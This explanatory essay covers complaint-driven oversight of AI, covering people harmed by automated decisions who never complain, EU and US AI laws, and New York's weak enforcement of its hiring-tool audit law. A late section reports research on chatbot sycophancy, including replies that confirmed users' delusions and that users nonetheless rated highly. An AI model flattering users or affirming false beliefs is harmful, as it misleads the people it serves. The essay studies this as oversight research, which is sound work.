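# Complaint-driven oversight of AI and the harms of people who never complain

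## How complaint-driven oversight works and what silence can mean

In complaint-driven oversight, a review starts when an affected person makes a complaint, appeal or report. Much of the checking of AI systems already in use works this way. A person contests a decision and a staff member reviews it, or a regulator receives complaints and investigates. Legislatures, tax authorities, labour inspectorates and insurers were relying on complaints long before AI, and much of the evidence about how well this kind of oversight works comes from those fields. Its weak point is the non-complainer, a person who is harmed but, for whatever reason, makes no complaint, appeal or report.

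A British case shows the problem. In June 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, reported on a crackdown on child benefit fraud by the tax authority, HMRC. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit. The data wrongly recorded them as having emigrated, and HMRC, short of experienced staff, had dropped a check against payroll tax records. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) noted that the auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions.

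Two of those families could have the same wrong entry in the same data. One works out that HMRC thinks it has left the country, telephones, sends in payslips and gets its money back. The other sees a smaller bank balance, assumes that some rule has changed, and does nothing. Only the first family gives HMRC any sign of the error. The press accounts describe a scheme that relied on faulty data and do not mention AI, but an AI system that flagged the same families would presumably leave them in the same position.

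### Reviewing a case and reviewing a system

The first family's telephone call leads to a case review, which is a second look at one decision or interaction, usually by a human. A system review is an investigation of how a system treats everyone it affects. In the child benefit scheme, a case review restores one family's payments, while a system review examines how many other families the same data flagged and whether the payroll check should be brought back.

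The EU's AI Act gives people two ways to raise concerns, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Obligations regarding other AI systems*. Anyone with reason to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which takes such complaints into account when it supervises AI systems. Separately, a person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can demand an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

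Reviewing an AI system takes more than reviewing many individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of an AI module that evaluates job applicants on video. Some overseers check individual applicants for poor audio or an accent that the software transcribes badly. Others track how suitability ratings shift between subgroups of applicants over time, and the two groups of overseers report to each other. The division matters because the software's trouble with an accent may look like a bad recording in one applicant's file and become recognisable only across many files.

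The same limit applies to the person who complains. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, point out that people may not know whether their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with other people's experiences. They also observe that research on fairness in machine learning has mostly considered individual experience in order to change that person's outcome, and has seldom used it as evidence for a collective judgment on the system.

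### Fire alarms and police patrols

The two basic ways of overseeing an organisation are usually called "police patrols" and "fire alarms", terms that come from a study of the US Congress, McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) sets out their definitions. On patrol, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations and to discourage new ones. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse agencies of breaking with Congress's goals, and seek remedies. The manual's example of a patrol is the annual budget hearings, and its example of an alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals, where news reports and an inspector general's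 findings prompted congressional investigations and then legislation.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued, against critics who thought Congress neglected oversight, that waiting for alarms is often the better use of effort. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, restate the core of the argument: outsiders do the watching, so the overseer learns of bad performance with little or no effort, and officials who expect an alarm have a reason to behave. Outsiders can also cover more activities, in greater depth, than Congress could alone. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the 1984 paper, adds that legislators state their goals so vaguely that violations are hard to detect until a third party complains, and that a complaint identifies exactly which citizen or agency has suffered.

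Most of this argument applies to AI, although it was not made about AI. A regulator cannot read each of the millions of decisions a system makes, and a person who knows the facts of a case can often spot an error that the data do not show. Complaints can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. An auditor typically starts from a list of groups to compare, but Dai and colleagues note that problems may emerge only after deployment and that the subgroups that matter may not be obvious beforehand. They also argue that, apart from efficiency, people ought to have a voice in how a system treats them, which audits by developers and outside experts do not provide.

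Later work has been less confident, with doubts about the people relied on to raise the alarm, whom Cameron and Gordon call sentinels. They describe a model by Prendergast in which clients of a public agency complain when it refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one, whether or not they deserve it, much as students complain only about marks that are too low. They also describe work by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on appeal courts, in which a dissenting judge with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening.

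The efficiency argument also has a gap when people who are harmed never complain. The overseer learns of problems with little effort because somebody else supplies the time, knowledge and nerve that a complaint takes. In congressional politics, an organised interest group often does this, but a family whose child benefit has stopped may have no such group behind it. The 1984 argument was also about what serves Congress, and a complaint system can serve an overseer well even when most of the people harmed get no review.

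### The stages between a harm and a review

Before a review begins, a person who has been harmed must notice the harm, trace it to a decision or a system, know where to complain, and decide to complain. Somebody then has to record the complaint and act on it.

The best-known account of how a harm becomes a complaint comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The paper gives the example of shipyard workers with asbestosis, who for years took it for granted that a man who had installed insulation for a decade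 would have trouble breathing. They could name the injury, blame the employer or the asbestos manufacturer, and claim compensation only after they stopped assuming this was normal.

Felstiner and his co-authors concluded from earlier studies that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most of the others drop out early. People may not see the experience as an injury, may see it as one but blame nobody, or may tell their friends but never the organisation. Felstiner and his co-authors suspected that naming, or recognising the injury, might matter more than any later step. With automated decisions, blaming someone for the injury may be as hard as naming it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that individuals might not always be aware that they are subject to automated decision-making (EDPS,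 2025).

Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that the scheme's stages run into one another and that many unperceived injuries will never appear in any researcher's data. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, found many sorting mechanisms along the way, shaped by institutions, politics, culture and the other people involved. It describes the process as iterative, whereas the original scheme was linear. For instance, a person may learn what the injury was only when an adviser explains it, halfway through a complaint. The sequence is still useful for tracking where people drop out, since a person who fails at any stage never gets a review by this route.

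That is why the probabilities multiply. If each figure is the share of people who pass a stage among those who reached it, then the share of harmed people who complain is:

notices × traces × knows where to complain × decides to complain

The table applies this to two groups, with invented figures.

| Share who pass each stage, of those who reach it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 50% | 40% |
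| Trace it to a decision or system | 50% | 25% |
| Know where to complain | 80% | 50% |
| Decide to complain | 50% | 40% |
| Share of harmed people who complain (product) | 10% | 2% |

Group A does at most twice as well as Group B at any single stage, yet its harmed members are five times as likely to complain. If the organisation records and acts on 80% of complaints at the last stage, 8% of the harmed people in Group A get a review, compared with 1.6% of those in Group B.

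Multiplication also limits what late remedies can achieve. Suppose a free advice service persuades everyone who knows where to complain to do so. The share who complain rises to 20% in Group A and 5% in Group B. The ratio between the groups falls from five to four, but the gap widens from 8 percentage points to 15. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that the "access to justice" reforms of their day, such as small claims courts and waivers of court fees, had a similar effect. Help that arrives late in the process goes to people who have already got that far, and may add to inequalities that arose earlier, unseen.

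### Why a complaint count cannot separate harm from reporting

Three rates need keeping apart. The harm rate is the share of all affected people, or of all cases, in which the harm occurred. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who complain, appeal or report; in the table above it is 10% for Group A and 2% for Group B. The complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the reference population, meaning everyone the system affected. If every complaint comes from a harmed person and nobody complains twice, then:

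complaint rate = harm rate × reporting rate

Now give each group 10,000 people, and let the system harm 2% of Group A and 6% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 6% |
| People harmed | 200 | 600 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Complaints | 20 | 12 |
| Complaint rate | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Non-complainers | 180 | 588 |

Group B suffers three times as much harm as Group A, but its members are a fifth as likely to report it, so it files 0.6 times as many complaints, 12 to Group A's 20. An overseer who sees only the complaints will conclude that Group A has the bigger problem and will probably look there first.

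The overseer cannot calculate the harm rate from the number of complaints alone, because that number also depends on the share of harmed people who complain, which is unknown too. Twelve complaints from 10,000 people are equally consistent with a harm rate of 6% and a reporting rate of 2%, a harm rate of 1% and a reporting rate of 12%, or a harm rate of 0.12% with every harmed person complaining. Collecting complaints for longer gives a more precise complaint rate but leaves the harm and reporting rates as uncertain as before. The count establishes only that at least 12 people in Group B were harmed.

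The complaint count is a reliable floor on harm only if the complaints are valid. Dai and colleagues therefore model true and false reports with separate rates. If one in a thousand of the unharmed people in Group A complained by mistake, that would add about ten complaints to the 20 and raise the group's apparent harm by half. Case review can remove mistaken complaints, but it can't add the ones that harmed people never made.

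Real counts usually also depend on how widely a system is used, which the example holds constant by making the groups the same size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts of AI incidents combine how likely people are to report, how widely a system is deployed, and how often each use causes harm. Outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. A rising count may therefore mean a more dangerous system, a more popular one, or more press attention.

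Publicity alone can prompt people to report past harms. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme featuring a woman who had won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. The broadcast made them more willing to speak about searches that had already happened, and anyone who had judged the police by the earlier silence would have been wrong.

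Silence is therefore stronger evidence from some groups than from others. Suppose a system harms 50 people and each decides independently whether to complain. At Group A's reporting rate of 10%, the chance that nobody complains is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so silence would be good evidence against harm on that scale. At Group B's rate of 2%, the chance is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so silence is close to uninformative. Yet an overseer with no complaints on file is likely to treat both silences alike. Mengesha and colleagues list this as one of the standard errors in reading incident data, where analysts mistake sparse or missing data for an absence of harm.

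An overseer needs information from outside the complaint file to separate the two rates. Felstiner and colleagues note briefly that a researcher could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whether or not any buyer had noticed a problem. Random audits apply that idea to a whole system by reviewing cases chosen by chance. Statistical corrections still use the complaints but try to estimate how unevenly people report.

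## AI laws that rely on complaints, and the record in New York City

Few AI laws depend on complaints alone. Most also impose duties that apply whether or not anyone complains, such as an annual audit or a report after a serious incident. How well those duties protect people who never complain depends on which systems they cover, when they take effect and whether anyone checks that companies comply. New York City's law on automated hiring tools centres on a yearly audit, but the agency that enforces it has mostly waited for complaints.

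### European rules

Four articles of the EU's AI Act matter most here. Articles 85 and 86 contain the complaint and explanation rights described earlier. Articles 72 and 73 place duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

| Article | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | A high-risk system goes on the market | The provider collects and analyses data on its performance throughout its life |
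| 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider reports it to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it |
| 85 | A complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | The authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision |
| 86 | A request from a person whom a decision seriously affects | The organisation using the system explains its role in the decision |

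Article 85 allows a charity or a trade union to complain, as well as the person affected, but the Act does not oblige the authority to investigate or to give the complainant a decision. The authority can also investigate without a complaint, so how much it relies on complaints is largely its own choice.

Article 73 does not formally depend on complaints. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against job applicants could qualify. But the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it may well learn of discrimination only because somebody complained. Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal the problem earlier if employers give the provider data on whom the tool rejects.

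For now, these provisions offer little to someone rejected by a hiring tool. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems less than a week before they were due to apply. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Articles 72, 73 and 86 all concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect on hiring before December 2027. Article 85 covers the whole Act, and people can already use it to complain about, for instance, a prohibited practice.

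One amendment may help people who never complain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Companies often need to know applicants' ethnicity or health status to check whether a system disadvantages a group, but data protection law restricts the use of this information. The change makes it easier to look for discrimination before anyone alleges it, but doesn't require companies to do so.

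Until the high-risk rules apply, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more usable right. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company makes such a decision on the basis of consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. This leads only to a review of the individual case, and only if the person asks. Article 22 also may not apply if an employee makes the final choice, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023 when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that, as of 1 July 2026, a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR still had to pass through the EU's legislative process.

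### State laws in the United States

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires the attorney general to maintain an online form for consumers' complaints. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general may demand information from the company, such as the system's purpose, the data behind it and its known limitations. Individuals cannot sue under the Act. The Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups does not prove intent on its own, so a complainant who managed to learn that a system rejected one group far more often than another would still need evidence of the company's intent.

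Colorado moved closer to this model when it replaced its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, before the act took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

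Two of the duties that Colorado dropped would have worked without complaints, and they came closest to system review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments. What remains is a form of case review that depends more heavily on the individual. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, describes rights to disclosure, to correction of inaccurate personal data, and, in some cases, to human review after an adverse decision. Many industries are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue violators.

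Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028 under its frontier AI law, SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits do not depend on complaints. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and not to an employer that ranks applicants or an insurer that screens claims, even if their software runs on one of those models.

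### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City has applied a yearly audit requirement to ordinary employers since 5 July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

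DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the employer's three duties. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. A general notice on the employment section of its website is enough for job applicants.

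The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Lawyers and regulators in the United States have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The auditor normally calculates the ratios from records of the people the tool has assessed, including those who never complained, so the audit provides the reference population that a complaint file lacks.

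However, the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. It also does not test whether the tool measures anything useful. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. A tool that made such errors equally often for every group would have impact ratios close to 1. Local Law 144 does not require any particular action when a ratio is poor, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

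People can complain by calling 311, the city's general helpline, or through DCWP's website. DCWP asks them to describe the job, name the tool and its type, say what notice they received and explain the suspected violation. It investigates only missing audits, summaries and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. State auditors found that the commission had left some housing discrimination cases unresolved for years, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025). Those cases did not concern hiring or AI.

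### What employers published

In the months after enforcement began, researchers led by a team at Cornell University checked what an ordinary applicant could find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the audit summary and the notice from each of 391 employers and recorded how easy they were to find and use. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

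The other 373 employers published no audit, but they did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that counts the score as one factor among several can conclude that it has nothing to audit or disclose, and nobody outside the company can check. The researchers called this situation "null compliance" because an employer that posts nothing on its website may be either obeying the law or breaking it.

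The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool, so the published audits may be the favourable ones. If so, the audits have the same kind of selection bias as complaints, except that employers rather than applicants choose what the overseer sees.

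A missing notice also prevents complaints directly. Rejected applicants can rarely tell from the rejection that software played a part, so the notice is their main way to find out. Without it, they have no particular reason to suspect a violation and cannot give DCWP the name of the tool. If only one in ten harmed applicants receives a notice and the others never discover the tool, the reporting rate can't exceed 10%. Breaches of the notice rule itself are even harder to report, because the people with grounds to complain are those the employer did not inform.

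Perversely, an employer that publishes a flawed audit is open to criticism from researchers, journalists and the city, while one that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing looks the same as an employer with no tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits, two of which had later taken them down. More than a year after enforcement began, DCWP told the news service that it had received no complaints under the law.

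### The State Comptroller's audit

There had been two complaints by the end of June 2025, according to an audit of DCWP that the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published in December 2025. The audit covers July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read DCWP's procedures and complaint records, made test calls to 311, and repeated DCWP's earlier compliance review.

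The auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools, and operators routed three of them correctly. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog, reports that operators sent eight of the other nine callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about automated hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt report that the city's website gave no explicit guidance on filing such a complaint.

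Twelve calls are too few for a precise estimate. If each call had the same independent chance of being routed correctly, three correct routings in 12 calls would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 57%. Even at the top of that range, more than four callers in ten would fail to reach the right agency.

Lost calls alone still cannot explain why there were so few complaints. If both recorded complaints came by telephone and only a quarter of such calls got through, roughly eight people tried to complain in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Either violations that affected applicants were very rare, or almost none of the affected applicants tried to complain. The scarcity of notices makes the second explanation more plausible, but the audit cannot confirm it because it did not measure how many applicants were assessed by a tool without being told.

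In their second test, the auditors rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies with published bias audits. DCWP had identified one problem. From the same material, the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They explained that DCWP had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had an arrangement with that office for technical help in evaluating tools (Nelson Mullins, 2026).

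The comparison reflects badly on DCWP, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The 17 problems are potential violations of the audit and posting rules, not proven discrimination, and no investigation has confirmed them. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so every company had already disclosed something. The review therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in documents it had. It does not estimate how many employers used a covered tool and disclosed nothing, and the harm from missing notices would come from those employers.

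According to Timko and Schmidt, the law allows DCWP to enforce it proactively, without waiting for complaints, but DCWP rarely did so and did not routinely track when companies' annual audits fell due. DCWP might also have searched, as the auditors did, federal employment discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for the names of companies that sold or used hiring tools. Such a search still relies on people who complain, but it reaches beyond those who know about Local Law 144.

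### The agency's reply and what changed in 2026

Six months before the audit appeared, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency, DCWP, had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described public hearings, roundtables and messages to community groups, reported that there had not been a significant number of complaints, and promised to continue an "education-first approach". The auditors judged the outreach minimal and noted that DCWP had never examined why there were so few complaints.

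In its reply to the audit, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. Limited resources are a serious constraint, since an agency without engineers or new money will struggle to inspect hiring software across a whole city. DCWP's argument about evidence is weaker because it had two complaints and a review of companies that had chosen to publish, and neither source would have revealed widespread failure to disclose.

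The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, train staff across its divisions, and track each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to monitor the annual audit requirement, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research the low number of complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might review some of them. The steps it declined were aimed at applicants who don't know they can complain, whereas most of what it accepted helps people who already intend to.

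DCWP has since become larger and more assertive. Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. In May he told the Council that the agency had an authorised headcount of 561, the highest in its history, although only 409 posts were active (Levine, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). By November it had a new Research and Analytics Division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

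The agency can also act in the job market without waiting for each applicant to complain. In one week of February 2026, it carried out inspections across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies (DCWP, 2026). The campaign targeted predatory practices by employment agencies, and the announcement presented it as protection for job seekers. In a similar sweep, the agency could ask employers which hiring tools they use and why they consider them outside Local Law 144, which would address the ambiguity that *Null Compliance* identified.

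Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. Levine's May testimony covers many actions, including ones on delivery workers' pay, shift scheduling, hotel fees and debt collection, but does not mention the law. In August 2026 DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, linked to an online complaint form and listed the three violations that people can report. It still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. In the autumn Levine set out a broader strategy for AI. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, the strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

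The City Council has ordered research that does not depend on complaints. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in May and referred to committee, that would create an AI oversight office within DCWP with an online complaints portal. People could use the portal to complain without calling 311. But the bill's summary refers to AI that violates consumer protection laws and does not mention hiring, and an applicant would still have to know that a tool had been involved.

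## Harms that people do not notice or do not trace to an AI system

A better complaint form helps rejected applicants only if they already suspect that something went wrong and that software played a part. Many people never suspect this. They may not know that a system assessed them, or they may know but be unable to see how it treated anyone else. Chatbot users may like a reply that harms them. Sometimes the harm falls on someone who never used the system or who is unable to complain.

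### When people do not know that AI was involved

In New York, missing notices kept applicants from knowing that hiring tools had assessed them. A lawsuit alleges something similar, on a larger scale, against Eightfold, whose software vets applicants for employers including Microsoft and PayPal. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software predicts whether applicants will suit a job, and labels them "team player" or "introvert", before a human reads the application. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled their personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent. Fortune (2026) reports that they are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives Americans rights over reports that outside companies compile about them, because they could not see or correct the information. Eightfold says that the allegations have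 no merit and that it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

Suppose Eightfold's software wrongly labels an applicant an introvert when the employer wants a salesperson. She could dispute the label if she saw it. Otherwise, any complaint she makes will be about the employer and won't appear in a count of complaints about the software.

The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that most companies using Eightfold never tell applicants about the AI screening, LegalReader reports. This is one side's account, and the lawsuit cannot show how many applicants are unaware of the screening, because everyone who joined it had found out.

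### When the harm shows only in comparison

Even applicants who know about the software cannot tell from their own rejections whether it discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that Workday, which sells human resources software, must face claims that its AI unlawfully weeded out people applying to other companies. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plaintiff alleges the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him.

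The plaintiff's hundred rejections suggest discrimination only if similarly qualified people did better, and he cannot see their results. If every applicant for such jobs had a 99% chance of rejection each time, regardless of group, about 37% of those who applied 100 times (0.99^100) would receive nothing but rejections.

An applicant who sees only her own rejection has little evidence of a disparity. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 90% of Group A and 95% of equally qualified people in Group B. Group B's selection rate is then half of Group A's, an impact ratio of 0.5, which is far below the 0.8 warning line. Out of 1,000 applicants from Group B, the tool rejects 950, and it would have rejected 900 at Group A's rate. The disparity accounts for 50 of the 950 rejections, or about one in 19, and nothing in the rejection letters distinguishes those 50 from the rest. Even an applicant who knew all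 these figures could reasonably conclude that her own rejection was probably ordinary. If everyone reasons this way, a severe disparity produces no complaints. Loan applicants would face the same problem.

Dai and colleagues observe that lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination are often class actions, even though individuals start them because of their own experiences. Discrimination law, like most research on fairness, focuses on how groups are treated.

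People can sometimes build the comparison themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers to estimate average pay and how far companies underpay them. Individual drivers already suspected underpayment, and the pooled figures helped them organise and influenced legislation. The paper also gives a medical example that does not involve AI. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccinations, but only a later analysis of pooled reports established that the added risk was largely confined to younger men.

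In both examples, the people affected had clues that job and loan applicants usually lack. A driver sees every payment and can compare it with a colleague's, and a patient with chest pain knows that something is wrong. Rejected applicants rarely know one another, and most of them expected to be rejected.

### When the harmful reply pleases the user

Some harmful chatbot replies get better ratings than ordinary ones. This happens even though people know that they are using AI, can read every word it produces, and can respond at once, typically by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

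In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases.

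The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users described everyday coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude's replies used words such as "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential for any such problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Assuming 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

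The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because a user may realise the mistake weeks later and not return to tell Claude, or may never realise it.

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions all received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The share was still above average where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that value judgments or actions had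 actually been distorted. In one typical case, a user sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me".

These ratings do not prove that people prefer to be misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly addressed these problems in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning people to different replies.

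The experiments concern sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

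In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their conduct. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving one changing people's minds.

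In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but sycophantic replies shifted both groups' judgment to a similar extent. A notice that would alert an applicant to a hiring tool may therefore do little to protect someone whom a chatbot is flattering.

### What a thumbs-down can and cannot find

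Suppose a company reviews only the conversations that users rate thumbs-down. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern Sharma and colleagues found, in which users rated the harmful conversations more favourably.

| | Ordinary conversations | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by users | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Share rated thumbs-down | 20% | 10% |
| Thumbs-down | 19,800 | 100 |
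| Thumbs-up | 79,200 | 900 |

Only 100 of the 19,900 thumbs-down conversations, or 0.5%, are harmful. A reviewer who picked rated conversations at random would find harm in 1% of them. Using a thumbs-down to trigger review therefore finds this kind of harm at half the rate of random selection.

A thumbs-down is still useful for other failures, such as an answer the user recognises as wrong or a drafted message the user regrets while the conversation is still open. But the company cannot treat a low rate of thumbs-down as evidence that users' beliefs and judgments are safe. In the child benefit case, people who did not complain gave HMRC no information, but a satisfied, misled user gives the company a positive rating, which is worse if the company trains its next model on the ratings.

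### When the harmed person is not the user, or cannot complain

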